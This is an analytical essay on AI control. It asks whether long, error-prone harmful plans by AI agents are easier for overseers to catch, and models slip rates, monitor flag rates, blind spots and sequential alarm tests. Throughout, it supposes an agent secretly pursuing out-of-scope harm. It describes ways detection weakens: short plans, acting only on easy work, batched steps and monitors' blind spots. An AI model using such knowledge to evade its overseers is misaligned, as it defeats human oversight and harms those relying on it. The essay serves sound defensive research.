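# Do long, error-prone AI agent plans make misbehaviour easier to detect?

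## The claim and the terms needed to test it

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as a command line or a web browser, over many steps. A step is one action and its result, such as running a command and getting back output or an error message. A run is everything the agent does on one assignment. The record is the stored log of that run, including the actions, the results and any reasoning the agent wrote out. Agents now repair software, operate computers and carry out research in runs that can reach hundreds of steps, often with little human oversight, as Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*.

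Suppose that an agent sets out to do something harmful during such a run, and that the harm takes many steps. The overseer (the person or company answerable for the agent) needs to notice only one of those steps to discover the plan. An agent that makes mistakes and tries again adds more steps to the record, and each gives the overseer another chance to notice. If this is right, longer plans and more frequent errors both make misbehaviour easier to detect, and some agents may be too unreliable to do serious harm in secret even if they try.

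The argument matters most for AI control, the branch of AI safety that looks for measures that work even if the agent is trying to do harm. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a shared research agenda, uses the term for set-ups that can monitor an AI system and intervene while the system is actively trying to subvert the safeguards. Since these measures cannot rely on the agent's good intentions, confidence in them needs another basis, and the large number of things an agent would have to get right is one candidate.

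### Origins in computer security

People who defend computer networks have long worked with the "defender's dilemma", the rule that an intruder needs to break into only one machine to compromise the whole organisation. In *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, Richard Bejtlich (2009), a specialist in detecting intrusions, proposed an opposing "intruder's dilemma", in which the defender needs to detect only one sign of the intruder's presence to start responding. He added that an intrusion is more likely to be discovered as it spreads to more machines. But he said the defender has to know where and when to look and be able to see what is happening there, which security teams often cannot because other people own the computers.

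In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011) of the defence contractor Lockheed Martin gave the idea more structure by dividing an intrusion into seven phases: reconnaissance, preparing the malicious payload, delivery, exploitation, installation, remote command and control, and action on the intruder's objective. They called this sequence the "intrusion kill chain", after a military term for the stages of an attack. The intruder has to complete every phase, so one effective countermeasure at any phase stops the attempt. Intruders who repeat their attempts also put themselves at a disadvantage, because whatever defenders learn from one attempt helps them recognise the next.

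Their case study shows that a little repetition can be enough to link attacks. In March 2009 Lockheed Martin's staff dealt with three malicious emails in three weeks. The third came from a new sender to new recipients on a new subject, and it exploited a software flaw that the vendor did not yet know about. The team still linked it to the earlier attempts because the sender had connected through the same internet address as in the second attempt and the hidden program inside the attachment was identical.

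Two qualifications from this literature carry over to AI. The first is that detecting an intrusion doesn't guarantee stopping it. Hutchins and colleagues say that a defender who detects an intrusion at one phase should assume that all the earlier phases have succeeded, and a defender who detects only the last phase may be too late. The second is that intruders are harder to detect when they look like staff. In 2011 Lockheed Martin found an intruder in its network using legitimate credentials, whom its security team had at first taken for a new colleague. "We almost missed it," its director of cybersecurity, Steve Adegbite, told Dark Reading (2013) in *How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack*.

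An AI agent is more like that intruder than like a stranger probing from outside. It has valid access, and most of its activity is work its overseer asked for. But the overseer has visibility that Bejtlich's security teams often lacked, because an agent acts through tools that somebody else operates, and the operator can log every call. How much the intruder's dilemma helps overseers detect misbehaviour by AI agents therefore depends on what they do with the log.

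### Monitors, audits and tripwires

On a short task, a person can approve each of an agent's actions before it happens. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, this is not possible when an agent runs unattended for a long time. Overseers therefore combine other monitoring methods.

A monitor is a program, often another AI model, that reads steps or whole records and scores how suspicious they are. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Singapore AISI, 2026) lists filters, event loggers and anomaly detectors among the types of monitor, and notes that monitors can watch a system's inputs, outputs, written reasoning or internal computation. A monitor can read every step of every run, but its readings are often shallow. A model's actions and their results are firmer evidence than its written reasoning, which does not always reflect how it reached its decision.

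An audit is a later, closer review of a chosen sample of steps or runs. An auditor can trace related steps through the record, compare them with the assignment and ask what each one was for. *Incident Detection Paradigms* (Bejtlich, 2009) describes a similar practice, "retrospective security analysis", in which analysts who learn a new sign of intrusion search their stored evidence for it. Audits can catch what monitors missed, but only after the event and only in the part of the record they cover.

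A tripwire is a planted object or rule that legitimate work should not touch and that raises an alert when something does. The security equivalent is the honeypot, a decoy system with no honest use, which Hutchins and colleagues include among their defences along with intrusion detection systems and audit logs. A tripwire detects only contact with itself, so it gives no information about the rest of the run. Its alert is stronger evidence of misbehaviour than a raised suspicion score because there are few innocent explanations for it, although a confused agent can trigger one by accident.

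None of these settles whether misbehaviour occurred. Bejtlich treats every alert as an indicator, a reason to begin an analysis, and holds that an analyst still needs enough evidence to confirm it. Some alerts will be false alarms, meaning alerts on runs without misbehaviour. These take up staff time and can disrupt legitimate work. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026), a paper on trust in long-running agents, notes that its own method carries this risk, since an overly cautious monitor can interrupt experts who are doing their jobs.

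### An example with 40 steps or 4

Suppose an agent doing a data job produces a record of 500 steps, and during the run it also pursues a harmful plan outside its authorised scope. Plan length, *k*, is the number of steps the harmful plan needs, which is 40 in one version of this example and 4 in the other. Record length, *n*, is the total number of steps in the record, including harmless ones, which is 500 in both versions.

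| | Long plan | Short plan |
|---|---|---|
| Record length (*n*) | 500 | 500 |
| Plan length (*k*) | 40 | 4 |
| Plan's share of the record | 8% | 0.8% |
| All other steps | 460 | 496 |

These numbers are illustrative and are not drawn from any incident or measurement. The runs that Rahman and colleagues collected averaged 28 steps in software engineering and 33 in terminal work, and the longest had about 200, so a 500-step job is long by comparison.

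The long plan gives the overseer ten times as many chances to detect it as the short one. An auditor who read 25 steps picked at random would, on average, read two steps of the long plan, but most likely none of the short one. In both versions, the overseer still has to distinguish the plan from well over 400 other steps, any of which might set off a false alarm.

### Steps a plan needs, and slips

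The 40 steps are those that even a flawless agent with the same tools and permissions would have to take to carry out the plan. A slip is a mistaken or needless step, such as a mistyped command, a search in the wrong folder or a retry, whether or not the agent recovers from it. Slips are extra steps, not counted in *k*. If one step in ten went wrong and had to be repeated, the 40-step plan would leave about four extra traces, while the 4-step plan would have about a two-in-three chance of leaving none.

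Slips are common in ordinary runs. Rahman and colleagues had annotators mark mistakes in 2,518 real runs. They counted a step as an error only if it committed the agent to something, was wrong on the evidence then available, and led away from any path that could still solve the task. "Slip" is a broader term that also covers harmless detours. After their first mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never detected the mistake. So agents often leave their errors uncorrected in the record. Errors also cluster, and a step was roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong, so ten slips in a row may amount to a single piece of evidence.

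A slip is weaker evidence of wrongdoing than a step that a harmful plan needs, because runs without wrongdoing also contain many slips. In one run from the same study, an agent building a software project ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. The damage was severe, but it didn't require intent. A slip helps expose a harmful plan mainly when it draws attention to something the agent had no reason to be doing, such as an error message from a resource unrelated to the assignment.

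Developers have already based safety arguments on agents' slips. In its pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic (2025) argued that its model Claude Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks requiring more than tens of minutes of autonomous work. The company reasoned that if the model attempted sabotage of that complexity, it would "fail visibly often enough for us to notice a general tendency". This argument differs from the intruder's dilemma because the overseer can notice a pattern of failed attempts across many runs without having to catch the agent in any particular one. It assumes that there are many attempts and that the first success is not catastrophic. Anthropic acknowledged that its evidence gave strong reassurance against harm that would need long, reliable and undetected execution, but less against harm from one-off actions.

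### Two reasons for doubt

Evidence of misbehaviour may be harder to find in a long record. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that agents do so much, and the evidence about any one decision is so scattered, that people cannot easily tell which decisions to check. Steps that each look reasonable can still add up to a departure from the assignment. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading AI models to find the first mistake in a run. The highest accuracy was 26.8% on software-engineering runs and 32.3% on computer-use runs, and accuracy fell as runs grew longer.

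That result is a serious warning, but it doesn't directly measure how often a monitor would miss a harmful plan. The judges had to name the exact step at which a run went wrong, whereas an overseer facing the 40-step plan benefits from catching any step. The mistakes were also ordinary errors, and a deliberate plan might be easier to spot because it has nothing to do with the assignment, or harder because the agent is trying to hide it. A small model that Rahman and colleagues trained on the labelled runs did better than the large judges, which suggests that some of the difficulty came from the judges and not from the length of the records. The intruder's dilemma therefore holds only if each extra step raises the chance of detection more than the added clutter lowers it.

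The other doubt is that the advantage may last only while agents are clumsy or need many actions. Bejtlich conceded that human intruders likewise become harder to detect as they stay for less time and take less data, but this did not trouble him because an intruder who leaves quickly with little data has done little damage. That reasoning applies less well to AI agents, since a 4-step plan may do as much harm as a 40-step one. In one case, clearing a single directory destroyed weeks of computation.

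Agents could come to need fewer traces in two ways, and either can happen without the other. The first is greater reliability, which removes slips. Researchers track reliability with the time horizon, which is the length of task an agent completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Rahman and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of task agents complete unsupervised doubles roughly twice a year. An agent that only becomes more reliable still has to take the 40 necessary steps. The second way is through more powerful tools or wider permissions, which can reduce that number even if the agent is no more careful than before.

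Anthropic has had to adapt its own argument. The contents list of its February 2026 Risk Report still had an entry for limited capabilities in long software tasks. In August the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", The Next Web (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August document, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz paraphrases one of the document's central arguments as saying that a model would have to think about the plan a great deal to succeed even once, and so would get caught at least once. He is sceptical, partly because the warning signs might not stand out from the lesser misbehaviour that developers already detect and tolerate.

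## Estimating how many steps and slips a harmful plan involves

A harmful plan may require an agent to get so many things right that it would get caught at least once. To judge whether this is true of a particular plan, the overseer has to estimate how many steps the plan needs and how often the agent would slip while carrying it out.

To estimate plan length (*k*), the overseer can set up an authorised task with the same structure in a test environment and give it to the agent, or to a skilled person with the same tools and permissions. The number of steps in the shortest successful run, excluding slips, is an upper limit on *k*, since a shorter route may exist. The overseer should count steps in the same unit as the log, so a command that launches a script of thirty operations counts as one step if the log shows only the command. An agent that intends harm can take the shortest route it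 knows, so a cautious overseer uses the lowest credible *k*.

### A constant slip rate

The simplest model gives every step the same chance, *e*, of being a slip, whatever happened before it. The agent gets through one step cleanly with probability 1 − *e*, and through the whole plan with probability (1 − *e*)^*k*. The expected number of slips is *k* × *e*. For the 40-step and 4-step plans in the earlier example, this gives:

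| Slip rate (*e*) | Expected slips, 40 steps | Chance of no slip, 40 steps | Expected slips, 4 steps | Chance of no slip, 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 1.5% | 0.4 | 66% |
| 2% | 0.8 | 45% | 0.08 | 92% |
| 0.2% | 0.08 | 92% | 0.008 | 99% |

At a 2% slip rate, the agent has a little less than an even chance of completing the long plan without a slip. Cutting either the slip rate or the plan's length to a tenth raises that chance to about 92%, but only shortening the plan also removes necessary steps from the log.

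To estimate *e*, reviewers can count the slips in records of comparable work and divide by the number of steps. The estimate is imprecise when the sample is small. Ten slips in 500 steps give a rate of 2%, but the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 3.6%. At those two rates, the chance that a 40-step plan contains no slips is 67% and 23% respectively. Even if reviewers find no slips in 500 steps, the true rate could be as high as 0.6%. An overseer relying on slips to expose harm should use the low end of the interval, because overestimating *e* makes harm seem easier to detect than it is.

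How often an agent slips in ordinary work may also be a poor guide to how often it would slip in a harmful plan. The plan could take the agent into unfamiliar parts of a system, where it would slip more often, or it could consist of actions the agent has performed many times on legitimate jobs.

### Ord's half-life model and its test

Few published studies count slips per step. Many more report how often agents finish tasks, and one might try to infer a slip rate from those figures. The best-known figures come from METR, a research non-profit that measures the time horizons of AI models.

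Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a single number per agent, its half-life, could describe METR's results about as well as METR's two-parameter curve. He measured a task's length by the minutes a person would need, and assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute. Its success rate then falls exponentially as tasks get longer. An agent with a half-life of one hour finishes half of its one-hour tasks, a quarter of its two-hour tasks and an eighth of its three-hour tasks. This is the constant-slip model with minutes in place of steps, and with failures that end the whole task in place of slips.

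Ord suggested that the pattern arises because a long task is a chain of subtasks, and an agent that fails any one of them fails the whole task. If so, he reasoned, agents at the time were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

One of the model's predictions can be tested against METR's figures. If an agent's chance of success falls to 50% at some task length, it should be 80% at ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322, of that length. As a rough check, three stretches in a row, each with an 80% chance of success, give an overall chance of 0.8³, or about 51%. So the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon for every agent.

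The measured ratios are lower than the half-life model predicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord judged to be within the margin of error. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, or ratios of 0.17 to 0.25. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's original task suite gave 27 minutes against 4 hours 49 minutes, a ratio of about 0.09. From that 50% horizon, the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes and a 94% success rate on 27-minute tasks. METR's estimate of 80% implies about three times as many failures on those tasks as the model predicts.

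In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, which has one extra parameter that lets the failure rate rise or fall during a task, and the rate fell for every AI model in the analysis. The typical value of this parameter, about 0.6, implies an 80% horizon of roughly 0.15 times the 50% horizon. That is close to what METR found for most models but well above the ratio for Opus 4.5. Ord was puzzled that the fitted value for Opus 4.5 was similar to those for other models, and he cautioned that the data on any single model are noisy.

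He also pointed out that the Weibull curve and METR's own curve fit the data about equally well but give very different estimates for very reliable performance. The 99% horizon from the Weibull curve is a twentieth as long as the one from METR's. An overseer therefore cannot use these curves to estimate how long a plan an agent could complete almost every time.

Even a better curve would not give a slip rate, because METR's data record only whether the agent finished the task. They don't show slips that the agent recovered from, and some failures happen because the agent lacks a skill, not because it slipped. The time a task takes a person is also only a rough guide to its difficulty, and an even rougher one to the number of steps. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. It found that tasks taking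 a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks taking 2 minutes, although difficulty rose steadily outside that range.

### Uneven difficulty and clustered slips

A failure rate that falls with task length might mean that agents make fewer mistakes as they go, or only that some tasks are harder than others of the same length. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of its tasks and 16 hours on the other half, with a constant failure rate within every task. Over all the tasks together, its 80% horizon is 40 minutes and its 50% horizon is about three hours, a ratio of 0.22. The combined failure rate appears to fall because the hard tasks produce most of the early failures, and the successes on long tasks come mostly from the easy ones.

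Analysts have fitted two kinds of curve to METR's data. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that no curve of either kind, however precisely measured, can rule out a failure rate that rises within each task. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

Repeated runs of the same task help to distinguish between the explanations. If failures were random, several attempts at one task would often have different outcomes. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that about 60% of METR's sets of repeated attempts would be all successes or all failures if each attempt were independent and only the task's length affected the odds. The actual share was 83%. Some tasks are evidently easy for a given agent and others nearly impossible, in ways that their length does not predict.

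Zhao used the same kind of agreement between runs to test whether the failure rate changes within tasks, and found no model for which it clearly fell. For five leading models in METR's earlier data, the test rejected both a constant and a falling rate. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The test rests on assumptions that METR's data cannot verify, and the work is a single-author preprint for which AI assistants did much of the derivation. It gives good reason to doubt that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, but only weak evidence that they become more likely to fail. A firmer answer would require testing agents on the same task at several lengths. Zhao mentions controlled experiments, by Sinha and colleagues among others, that score errors step by step or vary the length of a task.

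When difficulty varies between runs, more plans finish without a slip than they would if every run had the average slip rate. Suppose the slip rate is zero in half of all runs and 4% in the other half. The average is still 2%, and a 40-step plan still has 0.8 expected slips. But every plan in the zero-rate runs has no slips, and neither do 20% of plans in the other runs. In total, 60% of plans have no slips, compared with 45% when every run has a 2% rate.

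For a given average slip rate, more variation between runs always means a larger share of plans with no slips, because the error-prone runs contain a disproportionate share of the mistakes. An agent that could choose when to act would give the overseer even fewer slips to notice if it waited for the kind of work it does well.

Slips also cluster within a run. If one slip makes the next step twelve times as likely to be a slip, in line with what Rahman and colleagues found for errors, and the overall rate stays at 2%, the chance of a clean 40-step plan rises from 45% to about 52%. Uneven difficulty changes that chance more, though the two effects can occur together. Part of the clustering Rahman and colleagues measured may also come from some runs being harder than others.

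*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey, advises against multiplying the reliabilities of components in a multi-agent system unless there are grounds for treating them as conditionally independent. The same caution applies to the steps of a plan. An overseer with enough records can avoid multiplying by taking stretches of 40 consecutive steps and measuring the share with no slips, separately for each kind of work. That share reflects any clustering of the agent's slips. The stretches need to come from many different runs, since a hundred stretches from one smooth run are little better as evidence than a single stretch.

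### Agents that retry

So far we have treated a slip as either happening or not, regardless of whether the agent recovers from it. Recovery greatly affects how often an agent finishes a plan, but it barely affects how many mistakes the agent leaves in the record.

An agent that succeeds at each step with 90% probability and stops at the first failure would finish a 40-step plan only 1.5% of the time. If it can try each step up to three times, it fails a step only when all three tries fail, which happens once in a thousand steps. It then finishes the plan with probability 0.999^40, or 96%. It makes an average of about 0.11 failed tries per step, or 4.4 over the plan. The chance that its record contains no failed try is still 1.5%.

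So an agent can reliably finish its plans and still leave evidence, but its completion rate is a poor guide to how much evidence it leaves. If the same agent improved to 99% per try, its completion rate would rise only from 96% to almost 100%, but its average number of failed tries per plan would fall by about nine-tenths, from 4.4 to 0.4, and two plans in three would contain none. An overseer who watched only the completion rate would see a slight improvement and miss the large drop in failed tries.

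The calculation assumes that each retry has a 90% chance of success, regardless of earlier failures. But when a step fails because the agent lacks a permission, the second and third tries will probably fail too. The agent then finishes less often than calculated, and its failures cluster at one point in the record. The overseer can also only see failures that are recorded. Some tools automatically repeat a request after a timeout and return only the final result, so the overseer needs a log of every call, including those the agent didn't see.

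Standard reliability scores don't capture this either. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 15 models on two benchmarks with twelve metrics and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. That is mildly encouraging for an overseer who hopes capable agents will keep making mistakes, but none of the twelve metrics counts slips per step. For example, "fault robustness" compares an agent's success rate under deliberately introduced faults, such as timeouts and error responses, with its normal success rate. An agent that overcomes every fault by retrying gets a full score, however many failed calls it makes. "Outcome consistency" is highest when an agent always succeeds at a task or always fails at it, so an agent can score high while making the same mistake every time.

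### Whether longer runs are messier

The models above assume a constant rate of slips per step, so they predict ten times as many slips in a forty-step plan as in a four-step one. If agents also became more erratic over the course of a plan, long plans would be easier to detect than their length alone implies. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, provides the most discussed evidence for this. It examines whether AI models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving in ways that serve no goal.

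The researchers gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error using a standard formula, error = bias² + variance. Bias is the error that remains in the model's average answer, and variance is the error that comes from its answers differing between attempts. They defined "error incoherence" as variance divided by total error. It ranges from 0, for a model that always chooses the same wrong option in a multiple-choice test, to 1, for a model whose errors are entirely inconsistent.

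The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in the summer of 2025 but are now well behind the leading models. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs from the benchmark SWE-bench, and questions designed to reveal unsafe attitudes. For the software repairs, they compared which unit tests (small automatic checks of the code) each attempt passed. They also trained small models to imitate, step by step, a procedure that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function.

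In every setting, error incoherence rose as the model reasoned for longer or took more actions. The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent in their errors on easy questions but slightly less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. In the imitation task, larger models reduced bias much faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to reach it consistently. Averaging many answers to the same question lowered the variance, as theory predicts, but Hägele and colleagues note that an agent acting in the world usually cannot undo its actions and try again.

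Critics have objected that the incoherence score measures variance's share of total error, not the error rate. Suppose one model has a total error of 20 units, half of it from variance, and a better model has a total error of 2 units, nine-tenths of it from variance. The better model has the higher incoherence score, 0.9 against 0.5, even though its variance is only 1.8 units, compared with 10 for the first model. A rising score therefore doesn't show that an agent makes more mistakes. Hägele and colleagues accept the distinction. They explain in a blog post on the paper that they mainly care about what errors look like, not how often they occur, and that dividing by total error separates the two questions. This is a fair defence of the measure, but it also means that the score can't serve as an estimate of *e*.

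The other main objection is that models reason for longer on harder questions, so the difficulty might cause the inconsistency, not the length. In the paper, the researchers raise this problem themselves and try to address it by comparing attempts at the same task. For each science question they split the attempts at the median reasoning length, and for each software task at the median number of actions. The longer attempts had clearly higher error incoherence, while average accuracy was similar in both halves.

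That comparison removes differences in difficulty between tasks, but it doesn't show that length causes inconsistency. On some questions, any model that thinks for longer may find more plausible wrong answers. In software work, mistakes may cause the length, since an agent that takes a wrong turn needs extra actions to recover. The direction of causation hardly matters to an overseer reading a finished record, because long records would contain more problems either way, but it matters a great deal for predicting what a harmful plan would look like. A 4-step plan that grew to 40 steps through mistakes is certain to be messy, but a plan that needs 40 steps even from a flawless agent may not be.

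The study also measured differences between runs, whereas slips occur within a run. An agent could take a different route each time without slipping, or make the same slip every time. The method also needs a known correct answer, which Hägele and colleagues acknowledge limits what they can measure about open-ended goals or hidden objectives. Their framework would classify an agent's consistently carrying out a harmful plan as bias. None of the tasks set an agent to carry out such a plan, so the results cannot show how many slips it would make.

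The paper therefore gives no reason to raise the slip estimate for long plans above what step counts and reviewed records support. It is more useful for comparing runs. Anthropic's 2025 argument relied on noticing a general tendency across many failed attempts at sabotage. If failures on long tasks vary between attempts, two failed attempts at the same harm may share few commands, and an overseer who searches only for a repeated sequence could miss the connection. A search for repeated contact with the same out-of-scope file, account or machine would be more likely to find it.

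## Calculating the chance of detection and the cost in false alarms

To calculate how likely a monitor is to catch a plan, an overseer who has estimated the plan's length (*k*) and the agent's slip rate (*e*) needs two more numbers: the chance that the monitor flags a necessary step (*u*) and the chance that it flags a slip (*v*).

### The detection formula

Take one necessary step, together with any slip the agent makes on the way to it. The monitor fails to flag the step itself with probability 1 − *u*. The agent slips with probability *e* and the monitor flags the slip with probability *v*, so the chance of a flagged slip is *ev* and the chance of no flagged slip is 1 − *ev*. The monitor therefore flags nothing at this point in the plan with probability (1 − *u*)(1 − *ev*). If the same numbers apply at every step, and the outcome at one step has no bearing on the next, it flags nothing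 in the whole plan with that probability raised to the power *k*. Hence:

chance of detection = 1 − [(1 − *u*)(1 − *ev*)]^*k*

Suppose *u* is 1%, *e* is 2% and *v* is 50%. Then *ev* is also 1%, and the probability that the monitor flags nothing at a given step is 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.9801. Over 40 steps that probability falls to 0.45, so the monitor catches the plan 55% of the time, compared with only 8% for a 4-step plan. A plan would need about 35 steps for a 50% chance of detection and about 150 for a 95% chance.

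| | 4 steps | 40 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u* = 1%, *e* = 2%, *v* = 50% | 8% | 55% | 98% |
| Same, but *v* = 5% | 4% | 36% | 89% |
| Same, but the agent never slips | 4% | 33% | 87% |

In the first row, slips contribute as much as necessary steps only because *v* is fifty times *u*. That ratio is generous, since honest runs (runs in which the agent does nothing wrong) contain slips too. At a 2% slip rate, an honest 500-step run has ten slips on average, and a monitor that flagged half of all slips would raise an alert on 99% of such runs. A *v* of 50% is realistic only for slips that show the agent straying outside its assignment. If a tenth of the slips in a harmful plan are of that kind, and the monitor flags half of those and ignores the rest, *v* is 5% and the second row applies. An overseer who estimates *e* by counting all slips in ordinary work therefore has to use a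 lower *v*.

### Plans that a monitor never recognises

Raising a probability to the power *k* assumes that the monitor's errors on different steps are independent. But a monitor that doesn't recognise the first step of a plan as harmful may miss the others for the same reason. For instance, if it doesn't recognise that a certain kind of file is sensitive, it would be no more likely to flag forty steps involving such files than one.

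Suppose the monitor can never recognise 30% of plans, but flags steps in the other 70% often enough to keep the average flag rate per step unchanged. A test that measured only this average would not reveal the difference. The table shows how the difference affects detection.

| Plan length | Every plan equally recognisable | 30% of plans never recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 4 steps | 8% | 8% |
| 40 steps | 55% | 48% |
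| 200 steps | 98% | 70% |

The blind spot makes almost no difference to detection of short plans, which the monitor would usually miss anyway. For long plans, it limits detection to 70%, however long the plan is. A second monitor raises that limit only if it can detect some of the plans that the first cannot. The simple formula's results therefore depend most on independence for long plans, where it gives very high detection rates.

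Steps within a single plan can also be related. Suppose the 40 steps consist of four batches of ten near-identical actions, and the monitor detects either all of a batch or none of it. The monitor then has four chances to detect misbehaviour instead of 40. If the chance of detection for each batch is the same as the formula gives for each step, the overall chance of detection falls from 55% to 8%.

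To estimate the ceiling, an overseer has to test the monitor on many different plans, since many steps from a few plans reveal little about it. If a monitor catches all of ten test plans, each long enough to give it ample chances, it could still have a blind spot covering up to 26% of plans, at 95% confidence. Bringing that limit below 5% takes 59 different plans without a miss. The result holds only for plans like the ones tested, and an agent that intends harm may choose a different kind.

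### Long records dilute weak evidence

The formula contains *k* but not *n*, the number of steps in the whole record. It assumes that *u* and *v* do not change with the amount of harmless work surrounding the plan. Whether this assumption is reasonable depends on how the overseer turns the scores of individual steps into a decision about the run.

One method is to add up the scores. Put them on a scale where honest steps average zero and have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of one. If the scores are independent, the total over *n* honest steps has a standard deviation of √*n*, because the random highs and lows partly cancel. If the agent also takes *k* suspicious steps that score *μ* higher on average, these raise the total by *kμ*. Measured against the ordinary variation between runs, the plan stands out by:

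*kμ*/√*n*

Ten suspicious steps with *μ* = 1 stand out by 1.0 standard deviation in a record of 100 steps, but by only 0.1 in a record of 10,000. With the alarm set to flag 1% of honest runs, the monitor would catch the plan about 9% of the time in the short record and 1.3% of the time in the long one, hardly more often than it flags honest runs.

Length therefore helps this kind of monitor only if the number of suspicious steps grows faster than √*n*. When a job becomes four times as long, a harmful plan stands out twice as much if its number of suspicious steps also quadruples, just as much as before if the number doubles, and half as much if it stays the same.

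Even the first of these results can fail, because scores within a run are seldom independent. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025), a paper on turning step scores into reliable alarms, notes that a scoring model's outputs over time generally depend on one another in complex ways. Some honest jobs, for example, may look slightly odd from start to finish. If the average score of honest runs varies from job to job with a standard deviation of just 0.1, the total over 500 steps has a standard deviation of 55 instead of 22. A 40-step plan with *μ* = 1 then stands out by 0.7 standard deviations instead of 1.8. Over longer records, this variation between jobs outweighs the random variation between steps, and even a plan that grows in proportion to the job stops becoming easier to detect. The overseer can recover some of the loss by comparing each run with others of the same kind.

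### Adding scores or flagging the worst step

Another method is to ignore the total and raise an alert if any single step scores above a threshold. The threshold must be higher for longer records, since more honest steps mean more chances of a high score by chance alone, but it rises slowly. To flag 1% of honest runs, it must be about 3.7 standard deviations for a 100-step record, 4.1 for 500 steps and 4.8 for 10,000.

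The better method depends on whether the evidence lies in many mildly suspicious steps or a few very suspicious ones. The table compares the methods for three plans within a 500-step record. It assumes that scores are independent and normally distributed, and that each method flags 1% of honest runs.

| Plan | Caught by adding scores | Caught by the worst step |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps, *μ* = 1 | 30% | 5% |
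| 4 steps, *μ* = 4 | 5% | 91% |
| 4 steps, *μ* = 1 | 2% | 1% |

A short plan can therefore be easy to catch if its steps are blatant, but both methods almost always miss one whose steps are only mildly suspicious.

Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, worked out where each method fails as the number of items grows very large. They considered *n* independent scores, a small fraction of which might be raised by the same amount, and asked when a test could detect that any were raised. If fewer than about √*n* are raised, adding up the scores cannot detect them. Flagging the single highest score works as well as any method if no more than about the fourth root of *n* are raised, but can do much worse than the best method when there are more. In a 500-step record these boundaries are about 22 and 5 steps, so the 40-step plan is above both and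 the 4-step plan is below both.

For the range in between, Donoho and Jin developed a method from an idea that the statistician John Tukey called "higher criticism". Tukey gave the example of a psychologist who finds that 11 of 250 tests are significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. The method makes the same comparison at many cut-offs. At each one, it counts the scores above it, subtracts the number expected by chance, and measures the excess in standard deviations. It then takes the largest excess.

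In one of their simulations, 1,000 of a million items had scores raised by 2.04 standard deviations. The sum of all the scores would be 2.04 standard deviations above the level expected by chance. But at a cut-off of 4.07, chance would produce about 23 high scores and the raised items would add about 21 more, an excess of 4.3 standard deviations. The most informative cut-off here is twice the typical score of a raised item, because as the cut-off rises, unraised scores become rare even faster than raised ones do.

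An overseer could apply the same test to a long record without guessing in advance whether a plan is short and blatant or long and subtle. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) notes that higher criticism reaches the theoretical limit of detection in many settings where scores are not normally distributed. But the theory's limitations matter more for agent records. It assumes independence, and Donoho and Jin caution that the number of items required can become enormous near the boundary of what is detectable. They leave open how well their results describe small samples, and a run of 500 steps is small by that standard.

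### Raising an alarm during the run

All these methods can be applied after the record is complete, but an overseer who hopes to stop a plan needs a test that can raise an alarm while the agent is still working. Statisticians call this sequential testing. Abraham Wald developed the classic version in the 1940s for industrial quality control. After each observation, the inspector divides the probability of seeing it if something is wrong by the probability of seeing it if all is well, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running total. The inspection ends with an alarm if the total reaches an upper limit, or with an all-clear if it reaches a lower one.

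Wald's test suits a batch of goods that is either good or bad throughout. An agent could work honestly for 300 steps before it starts a harmful plan, and by then the test would have cleared the run. E. S. Page's cumulative sum procedure (CUSUM), published in 1954, deals with this by never letting the total fall below zero. Honest steps keep the total near zero and suspicious steps raise it from there, so a long innocent history doesn't count in the agent's favour.

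A lower alarm limit makes the test faster but causes more false alarms. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, illustrate this with a stream of data whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at the 500th observation, a change too small to see by eye. CUSUM with a limit of 2 raised the alarm 60 observations after the change, but a limit of 1 would have caused a false alarm at observation 112.

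When false alarms are rare, the average delay of the best possible test is approximately:

|ln *α*|/*D*

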